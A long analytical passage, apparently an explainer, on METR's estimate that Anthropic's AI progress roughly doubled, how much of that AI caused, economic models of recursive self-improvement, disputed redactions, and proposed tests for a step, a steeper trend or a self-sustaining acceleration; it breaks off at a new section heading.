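METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

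METR placed the break in October 2025 and found that AECI scores had since grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes the finding that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in a year as between October 2023 and October 2025. After weighing the other evidence, most of the team settled on a factor of about two but said 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

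The wider range better reflects what METR knows. As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index, and the estimate changes a good deal when those vary.

| Analysis | Ratio |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, with unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
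| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's range across alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Much of the last range comes from assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. These assumptions matter because they determine how much improvement an index point represents. Suppose the score rises by 15.5 points in one year and 29.5 in a later year, a ratio of 1.9. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, a point in the later year might represent only 0.6 times as much improvement as a point in the earlier one. The later gain would then equal 17.7 of the earlier points, and the ratio would fall to 1.1. Collecting more scores on the same tasks would not show which scale is right.

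### Unreleased models and the earlier period

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Without them, the figure would measure what the company chose to sell rather than what it could build. Including them also makes a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump.

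Including unreleased models creates a problem because they have no release date. METR found it useful to record when each model became available to most employees, which gives a date for both released and unreleased models. Mixing these internal dates with public release dates would distort the slope. If the first model in a one-year period were dated by its public release and the last by an internal date two months ahead of any release, a year's progress would seem to have taken ten months, and the slope would be 20% too steep.

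The earlier period can affect the ratio just as much, because b₁ is in the denominator. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace for such a company was 20 points a year instead of 15.5, then 29.5 points is a 1.5-fold acceleration. Anthropic would still have doubled its earlier pace, but some of the increase would be recovery from a slow start, which is little evidence of AI's effect on research.

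The ratio of 1.4 with all developers' models raises a similar doubt. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. In the first case, the 1.9 would be partly an artefact. In the second, comparisons with other companies' models could hide some of Anthropic's real improvement.

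### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute could still have contributed to progress at its old rate, but then something else has to account for the whole increase, and its contribution must have more than doubled. Under Greenblatt's split, compute contributes 0.6 of the original rate of progress and software contributes 0.4. If the total rises from 1 to 2 while compute's part stays at 0.6, software's part has to rise to 1.4, so software must be improving 3.5 times as fast as before.

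An increase that large is possible, but it is a reason for caution. Software's share may be bigger than Greenblatt guessed, or the index may exaggerate the acceleration. In the assessment, which uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. Other inputs would probably have to increase a great deal to compensate.

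Such inputs include both AI labour and people. One Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor behind the speedup. METR judged that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. For October 2026 it put AI's share of the acceleration at roughly 80%, a subjective estimate that it calls substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed on AI's share.

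If progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI contributes 0.8 times the old rate, which is 40% of total progress. Without AI, progress would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI's progress multiplier is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Growth relative to earlier period | AI's share of the acceleration | Growth without AI | AI's progress multiplier |
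|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 100% | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 80% | 1.4 | 2.1 |

These multipliers are slightly too low because the table assumes AI had no effect in the earlier period. If AI was already making progress 1.15 times as fast in that period, which was the median answer in the AI 2027 forecasters' small survey, the multiplier in the central case rises from 1.7 to about 1.9. Together, METR's two best guesses therefore imply that progress was a little less than twice as fast as it would have been at the same company without AI. Both guesses are uncertain enough that the true multiplier could easily be above two.

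The blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread. Across the industry, the best scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Most of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not begin rising about twice as fast until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because agents were not good enough at the time. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

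This objection is only about what caused the doubling. METR's finding on computing doesn't fully answer it, because a company can get more out of a training method without its total computing growing any faster. The objection is also consistent with METR's allowance for other causes in late 2025 and with the lower ratio for all developers, whose earlier trend would already include OpenAI's acceleration. The disagreement is mainly about whether those causes still explain most of the pace a year later, and Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that might settle it.

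### Staff who feel twelve times as productive

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the results as very weak evidence. People often misjudge their own gains, and a few very high answers can raise the average. For example, if nine people answer 2 and one answers 100, the mean is about 12.

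Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies Greenblatt's definition of faster labour to an earlier claim of fourfold productivity, and calls a gain of that size very unlikely. By the same definition, the October figure would require employees to do 12 hours' work in each hour, including in meetings. Probably none of the people who responded by clicking on an emoji had that comparison in mind.

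But the twelvefold gain in labour could be accurate even if progress only doubled. A researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Every experiment still needs chips, and many ideas fail. The table applies the earlier conversions for AI research to a twelvefold gain in labour, again assuming that software supplies two fifths of progress.

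| How labour affects software progress | Software progress | Total progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half the gain lost | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Square root of the labour gain | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Strong complements | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The square root turns twelvefold labour into almost exactly doubled progress. The figures are therefore compatible, but this doesn't confirm either of them. A true productivity gain of 4 could also double progress if the shortage of chips cancelled only about a sixth of the gain.

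Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, though its *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to the figure. Under all of them, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Kwa presents this as a personal view that others at METR dispute. The estimate also concerns researchers' output rather than the pace of progress.

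### Claude "leads" a quarter of the research

In September 2026, Anthropic described a different measure, its R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

The 26% of work that Claude led is too small a share to double output by itself. If that work took no human time and nothing else changed, the staff could get through 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times, as much. To double their output, they would also have to do the remaining 74% about 1.5 times as fast with Claude as an assistant. That is quite possible, and it fits METR's interviews, in which staff said that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, although there were "signs of life" in more autonomous work. METR reports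 that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

The index could also rise without Claude replacing any existing work. Suppose people lead 100 projects, as they did before, and Claude adds 35 small ones that nobody would have attempted otherwise. Claude then leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26%. Whether that speeds up the company's progress depends on how valuable those 35 projects are. To use the index as evidence about speed, Anthropic would need to report how much of the work it would have done without Claude and how many hours people spent supervising Claude's share.

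Several commentators still extrapolate the index. Benjamin Todd, cited in thezvi's newsletter post about METR's assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, projects that Claude will be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Six months of ratings is a short record for such a projection. The last part of the work may also be the hardest to automate, since people presumably gave Claude the most suitable projects first.

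### What the benchmarks leave out

METR limits its finding to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. AECI consists of such tasks, and companies can train models on them most easily, so the index may exaggerate how much models have improved at work in general. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high. The failures of unguided research agents suggest that a model that solves twice as many graded problems may be no better at choosing which problems are worth solving.

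But the index can also miss improvements that matter to a laboratory. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the unreleased Model 2 scored only 1.5 AECI points above its predecessor, about a month of progress. Model 2 nevertheless made a big jump on Anthropic's test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers, on which Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%. Thezvi guesses that Anthropic built the model for internal research and did not bother with some of the general skills that raise the index. If so, the measured slope understates how useful the company's models have become to its own staff.

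Saturation makes both problems worse. As models approach the top of the older benchmarks, a few remaining hard tasks determine most of the difference between them, so errors in those tasks matter more. The difficulty also affects public models, not only Anthropic's internal ones. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that the capabilities of public models "are getting harder to measure".

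### Redactions and the dispute over the threshold

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose where the redactions affected its conclusions, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

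METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing or algorithmic ideas would halt progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the reasoning.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, replied on the day of publication. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would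 increase the risks that worry METR.

This is a serious argument for hiding methods, but a less convincing one for telling the public so little about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold, especially when the company was about to sell them shares. Someone who doesn't compete with Anthropic could read the full version. Thezvi, who considers the acceleration real and alarming, wants Congress to subpoena it.

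The August risk report shows why access matters. Its public version put the speedup below two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

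Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, goes further and writes that, from her reading of the November assessment and the policy, Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her conclusion is reasonable if the threshold requires the company to double its earlier pace, with AI as the main cause. If AI alone has to make progress twice as fast as it would be without AI, METR's central figures fall slightly short. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against the policy. That analysis can settle the dispute only if it gives both the size of the speed-up and the baseline used to measure it.

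### Testing the doubling on later models

Later scores can test both whether progress doubled in the year to October 2026 and whether it is still running at the doubled rate. A slowdown in 2027 would refute only the second claim. To test the first, an evaluator could give every Anthropic model since 2023 a new set of tasks, some easy enough to separate the older models and some hard enough to challenge the latest. The evaluator should fix the scale, the break date and the list of models before seeing any scores. Since METR would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3, the new scores would clearly refute the doubling if the whole interval for the new ratio lay below 1.3.

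The second claim can be tested against the earlier slope of about 15.5 AECI points a year. At double that rate, Anthropic's best score should rise by about 31 points between October 2026 and October 2027. At 1.3 times the old rate, it would rise by 20. If it rose by 16, with an error of 3 points either way, growth would be back near its old pace. The comparison would have to include unreleased models, and it would be unfair if Anthropic had deliberately slowed its research, as Amodei has urged the whole industry to do.

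Attributing the doubling to AI requires comparing groups, because every explanation of the doubling predicts the same rise in scores. Anthropic could give some research teams its current models and restrict others to the AI available in October 2025, with equal staff and chips, then compare how far each group reduced the computing needed to reach a fixed score. Under Greenblatt's split, attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI means that software would now improve at 0.6 on his scale without the newer AI and at 1.4 with it, so the teams with current models should make progress about 2.3 times as fast. If AI caused only half the acceleration, they would be about 1.6 times as fast. An interval for the measured ratio that was wholly below 1.6 would refute the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration.

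Comparing Anthropic with other companies is an easier but less precise test. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI has already had its acceleration from reasoning training and should stay on the trend it has followed since 2024. If AI assistance doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI's scores should accelerate again once its researchers rely on AI as heavily as Anthropic's do. If they didn't after a year of such heavy use, even with unreleased models included, that would be strong evidence against METR's attribution of the doubling to AI assistance.

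## One-time jump or self-sustaining acceleration

Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast because the company made one large change in how it does research, or because each model speeds up work on the next. A year of fast progress fits both explanations, but they differ in what happens afterwards, as a standard economic model of research shows.

### A single tenfold boost

Call the stock of knowledge in a field A and the research effort S, which includes people, equipment and computing. In a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, knowledge grows at the yearly rate

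g = c × S^a × A^(−b),

where c is a constant. The exponent a measures the returns to effort. If a is 0.5, four times the effort makes knowledge grow twice as fast. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5 and effort stays the same, growth halves each time knowledge quadruples.

The growth rate g stays constant when rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty. If effort grows at rate n, this happens when an = bg, so g = an/b.

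Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the model to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes a/b equal to 1. For example, suppose that a and b are both 0.5, and that a company's research effort suddenly increases tenfold, then keeps tripling each year from its new level.

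Growth immediately rises by a factor of 10^a, or 3.2. But the company uses up the easier ideas sooner, so growth falls back towards its steady rate, g = an/b, which the boost does not change. With ten times the effort, growth returns to that rate when A^b is 10^a times what it would have been without the boost. Efficiency therefore ends up 10^(a/b) times as high, which here is ten times. After t years, the efficiency gain is a factor of [10^a − (10^a − 1)e^(−bgt)]^(1/b).

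| Year after the boost | Growth rate at the end of the year (old rate = 1) | Years' worth of progress made during the year | Efficiency relative to no boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 9.1 |
| Long run | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The company ends up permanently about two years ahead and moves no faster than before. In the first year, though, an outsider would see the pace of software progress more than double. If software supplies two fifths of AI progress, as Greenblatt assumes, overall progress that year would be about 1.5 times as fast as before.

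This weakens an argument about Anthropic that Rodriguez makes in the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). She says a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. In the example, a single event keeps growth well above its old rate even after a year. Her argument does get stronger with each further year of fast progress. A hiring spree is also unlikely to produce a tenfold boost, since doubling the effort would multiply the growth rate by only 1.4 at first.

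### When research speeds up research

AI research differs from most other research because its product can join the staff. Suppose that people and chips stay fixed and that effort rises with efficiency as A^e. If e is 0.8, a 10% gain in efficiency adds about 8% to research effort. Putting this into the growth equation gives

g = c × A^(ae − b).

If ae exceeds b, each advance makes the next one come faster. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If ae is smaller than b, growth slows. In the table, all three cases start at a tripling per year, and a and b are again 0.5.

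| Feedback e | Efficiency after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (growth fades) | 2.8 times | 17 times | 80 times |
| 1.0 (growth stays constant) | 3.0 times | 27 times | 243 times |
| 1.2 (growth speeds up) | 3.2 times | 55 times | 2,890 times |

After one year the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart, but after five the fastest has gained 36 times as much as the slowest. In the last case, modeled efficiency becomes infinite after about nine years. That is impossible, so the model must stop applying before then. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for growth to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for capabilities that grow faster and faster without extra people or computing from outside.

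Feedback below the threshold still matters, because in practice companies keep adding people and chips. If that outside effort grows at rate n, the steady growth rate becomes

g = an/(b − ae).

When a equals b and e is 0.6, growth is 2.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback, and it stays at that rate. In this model, a single boost to effort produces a step, partial feedback produces a steeper line, and feedback above the threshold produces an upward curve. A doubling of the rate of progress that lasts for years would be a sustained acceleration, but it wouldn't show that the process could sustain itself.

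Even real self-sustaining acceleration might be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of training a model much more than with others. Suppose training requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI improves only one of them. Reducing that process from 50 units to 5 makes training 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold reduction, to 0.5, adds only 9%. Low limits on improvement have the same effect. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

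### Fifteen per cent per point

To apply the feedback condition, Cunningham and colleagues split e into two parts. One is how much a gain in efficiency raises a model's capabilities, and the other is how much more capable models add to research effort. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that

(a/b) × (effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency)

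exceeds 1.

They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparing models' scores with their training compute implies that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. When a/b is 1, growth sustains itself only if those 7 points triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for growth to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

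The comparison with actual gains starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released alongside Claude Code in February 2025, when nobody had clear evidence that AI sped engineers up at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had by then reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). To reach the threshold of about 15% per point, the staff would have needed a gain of roughly 9 to 12 times, depending on how one rounds the 15%.

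Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only labour, which is one part of research effort. If labour and computing matter equally, four times the labour gives twice the effort, and the return falls to 4% per point. However, the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and they expect the return to be rising.

They admit to having "almost no evidence" about this return, which matters more than anything else in the calculation. Studies of AI's effect on productivity compare people with and without AI, whereas the model depends on the effect of making AI slightly better. Companies could estimate the return from their accounts. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the return equals γ times the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents. γ measures how much a gain in capability is worth compared with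 running more agents, and older studies imply a value between 0.15 and 0.3 per index point. For the return to reach 15%, agents would have to take half of all research spending if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. No company has published this share, although OpenAI says that the portion of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

### Evidence since September

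The paper appeared on 15 September 2026, before METR reported that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as previously. In October, staff reported a twelvefold gain, which matches the threshold for 16 points, but the internal model behind that gain presumably scores well above Opus 4.8. If it scores 10 points higher, the return since Claude 3.7 Sonnet averages 10% per point for people's work, and about 5% per point for research effort if labour makes up half of that effort.

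The most recent return is more relevant than the average. The October gain was double the one for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That amounts to 15% per point only if the two models are no more than five points apart. Anthropic has recently gained about 30 points a year on its own index, so four months would add about 10 points, and the return would be 7% per point. This check is rough because the two indices use different scales and the reports come from emoji polls, but it gives no sign that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

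A different estimate of past progress would change the result more. The threshold depends on a/b, the growth in log efficiency divided by the growth in log effort. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of each.

| Efficiency per year | Research effort per year | a/b | Return needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 1.1 | 13% |
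| 3 times | 2 times | 1.6 | 10% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate covers every kind of software improvement, including those made after a model's initial training. If that estimate is right, the reported 9% exceeds the threshold, but the 4% figure, which allows for computing, does not. So the conclusion that feedback is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration is reasonable, but a plausible change in one input could overturn it.

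In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates from the doubled pace that software must be improving two to three times as fast. By the square-root conversion, this requires labour to be four to nine times as productive. She raises this figure to perhaps ten times today because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

In the growth model, software can keep improving 2.5 times as fast only if effort also grows 2.5 times as fast, which means about 16-fold a year instead of threefold. Growth in people and chips supplies the usual threefold, so AI's contribution to total effort has to grow about fivefold a year. Staff reported that AI multiplied their labour by 4 in April and by 12 in October. At that rate, the labour multiplier grows ninefold a year and AI's contribution to effort grows threefold. If those reports are accurate, that is not quite fast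 enough to sustain the new pace.

Agents working alone seem to stop finding improvements sooner than people do. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human experts produced gains for longer, at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run on one task.

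### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on b comes from outside AI. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in 2020 that industries from farming to semiconductors needed ever more research effort to keep growing at the same rate. This fall in research productivity shows only that b is above zero, not that b exceeds ae, though sceptics of an intelligence explosion often cite it.

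Research productivity can fall a long way even in a field where ideas get harder to find only slowly. Suppose a product's performance doubles every two years for 40 years, a gain of about a millionfold, and by the end the industry needs 20 times as many researchers. Each researcher then adds a twentieth as much to the growth rate. For growth to have stayed constant, b/a must be ln 20 divided by ln 2^20, or 0.22, so feedback would sustain itself here as soon as e exceeded 0.22.

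Estimates of a/b for AI software fall on both sides of the critical value of 1. If one measures research effort by counting papers, the central estimates are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the ranges are wide. Paper counts also leave out work inside companies and ideas from neighbouring fields. A calculation from OpenAI's computing spending and staff numbers gives 0.96 but leaves out the academic research that OpenAI builds on. Including that research would probably raise the figure, because academic effort has grown more slowly than OpenAI's.

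Assumptions about the supply of chips make an even bigger difference. If computing accounts for two thirds of the input to research and AI can replace only the labour, only a third of the measured return is available to the feedback loop, so a value of 0.96 becomes 0.32. Two forecasters can agree on the data and still reach opposite conclusions because one of them holds the supply of chips fixed. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate from price changes how easily labour can replace experimental computing, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

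Historical data probably can't settle this, because staff, chips and efficiency all grew together. Experiments could separate them:

- A laboratory could give research teams different amounts of labour and computing at random and compare their progress. AI agents could stand in for some of the labour to reduce the cost.
- Researchers could test whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, a shortage of chips matters less.
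- They could retrain old and new model designs on the same data, to find out how much apparent software progress really comes from better data.
- Managers could estimate how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, or with both. This is the cheapest option and the least reliable.

The second experiment matters because some improvements help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that much past progress came from such improvements. If that remains true, a company's progress would soon stall without new chips, even if it had excellent new methods and very capable AI. Testing methods at the largest scale is also very expensive, so only a few companies could do it.

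A more direct test would hold one team's staff and chip supply fixed and change only its AI, replacing each model with the next. Suppose the team triples the efficiency of its training methods in the first year. If it achieves clearly less than a tripling in each of the next two years, despite better AI, feedback in that period was too weak to sustain growth. The team would have to record any ideas it took from outside, since those would make the feedback look stronger than it was.

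### Claude Mythos as a step or a new slope

Scores on a capability index have risen roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute and efficiency combined, so growth at a steady rate appears as a straight line over time. Of the growth model's three patterns, a one-time boost shifts the line up, a lasting rise in the growth rate makes it steeper, and self-sustaining acceleration curves it upwards.

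Epoch AI tested these patterns on four measures of AI capability in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. Across three measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so a step and a new slope had arrived together. Several curves that bend upward predicted almost as well. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only a year of data from before reasoning models.

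Claude Mythos Preview came out that same month and scored well above Anthropic's own trend. Converting scores into other quantities is imprecise, and two analyses of this jump got different results. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the score into a task length of 87 hours, meaning that Mythos should complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates about 40 hours and counts the jump as six months of progress.

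Todd considers four explanations. First, the score may be a fluke, or Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow period. Second, the company may have used an unusually large amount of computing. Third, models may have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes, that continue to help on longer tasks. Fourth, AI may have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress became three times as fast. He finds the first two most plausible.

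The arithmetic supports his claim about computing. On Epoch's scale, 2.4 times as much training compute adds 5.8 points, which is how far Mythos stood above the old trend on Anthropic's index. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times the size, so an extra factor of 2.4 in training compute is easy to believe. A company can't repeat such a leap every two months. The leap brings forward progress that later models would have made, so the next few should gain less than usual.

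The feedback explanation looks much weaker for Mythos. Greenblatt put the real gain in labour at about 1.6 times, not the 4 times that staff reported. Todd estimates that this gain would speed up overall progress by only 1.2 times, whereas the feedback explanation would require a factor of three.

He also shows that a total's growth rate can rise even when no part's growth rate does. The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Most of this acceleration arises because Anthropic's revenue grows tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it increases. An industry-wide capability score can accelerate in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

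Results since the spring have made a single jump less likely. The public models alone could still fit one jump at Mythos and no other change, as thezvi grants, but the unreleased models do not fit that pattern. METR found that training compute did not grow faster, which counts against larger training runs as the explanation for the whole year's progress but does not rule out a larger run for Mythos.

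A steeper trend doesn't have to mean feedback. Epoch AI finds that the best score across all companies has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. If there were strong feedback throughout the industry, that line should have started to curve upward. nostalgebraist identified one acceleration each at OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company shows a second. The evidence up to autumn 2026 therefore best fits a steeper straight line for Anthropic. An upward curve remains possible, because it would have begun only about a year ago.

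### What the next models should score

The three patterns imply different gains for Anthropic's next models. Suppose its best score rose by 15.5 points in the year to October 2025 and by 29.5 in the following year. If the extra 14 points were a one-time step, growth should return to 15.5 points a year. If the slope changed, the score should rise by another 29.5 points the next year. If the score is on an upward curve where each year's gain is double the last, it should rise by 59.

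| Points gained after October 2026 | By January 2027 | By April 2027 | By October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step, then the old slope | 4 | 8 | 15.5 |
| Steeper line | 7 | 15 | 29.5 |
| Upward curve | 11 | 24 | 59 |

A single model released in January could not show which of the three predictions is right, because they are only 3 to 4 points apart then, and the difference between two models' scores is uncertain by about 5 points either way. That estimate assumes errors like those for Gemini 3 Pro, whose 90% interval in Epoch's data runs from 151.5 to 158.4. By April, the predictions are at least 7 points apart. A gain of 8 points by then would count strongly against the upward curve and moderately against the steeper line. A gain of 24 would rule out a finished step. The tests also have to stay hard enough that models don't score near the maximum, where a curve can look like a line.

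Chip rental prices offer evidence that doesn't depend on benchmarks. The cost of renting AI chips usually falls by about 30% a year, but Todd reports that it rose 30% in four months. If the value of AI workers keeps growing faster than companies can build chips, rents should keep rising. Strong demand from ordinary customers would also raise rents, so rising rents are consistent with a feedback loop but don't prove there is one. A return to the usual decline would be evidence against it.

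### Forecasts and the cost of waiting

The three patterns lead to very different forecasts. In spring 2026, Todd thought that existing trends would probably bring something like human-level AI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years, and that an acceleration could bring them in one to two. According to Cotra, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She calls the extrapolation naive because it assumes that no bottleneck appears.

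In an earlier survey, from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster an 8% chance, that AI progress would be three times as fast by 2029. That threshold is a useful dividing line because only the upward curve reaches it, around the end of 2026. Growth stays at 1.9 times the old rate on the steeper line and would return to the old rate after a one-time jump.

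Suppose a government wants certain protections in place before Anthropic's best score rises another 60 points (the figure is arbitrary).

| Pattern | Time until the score rises 60 points | Time left after waiting 6 months for more data |
|---|---|---|
| Step, then the old slope | 46 months | 40 months |
| Steeper line | 24 months | 18 months |
| Upward curve | 12 months | 6 months |

Six months of extra data would probably identify the pattern. If the protections take three months to put in place, the government can wait for that data in every case. If they take nine months, waiting would make them too late on the upward curve, although starting at once would have had them ready in time. If they take 20 months, waiting would make them too late on the steeper line as well. The value of waiting therefore depends mostly on how long the response takes, and slow measures such as new laws or secure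 data centres have to start before anyone knows which pattern is right. Starting early will waste some money and effort if the jump turns out to be over.

Faster progress also leaves less time to check each model. If a company releases a new model for every 8 points of improvement, it has about six months per model at the old pace and three on the steeper line. On the upward curve, a year from now, it would have five weeks. Rodriguez worries about this in particular, because each model would help build the next before anyone had finished testing it.

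Anthropic's own rule can apply before it is clear whether a speedup is self-sustaining. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, it applies once progress is, or seems likely to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. A temporary jump could trigger the rule, but a rule that required proof of self-sustaining acceleration would probably apply too late to be useful.

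Anthropic could also shorten the wait for everyone else by publishing each model's score when training ends. If outsiders see the score only when the model is released two months later, they lose two of the twelve months they would have under the upward curve.

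## The economy: tests for explosive growth

Some forecasters think AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today. Growth that fast would be obvious once it began, so the useful tests are those that could support or refute the claim years earlier.

### Thresholds and doubling times

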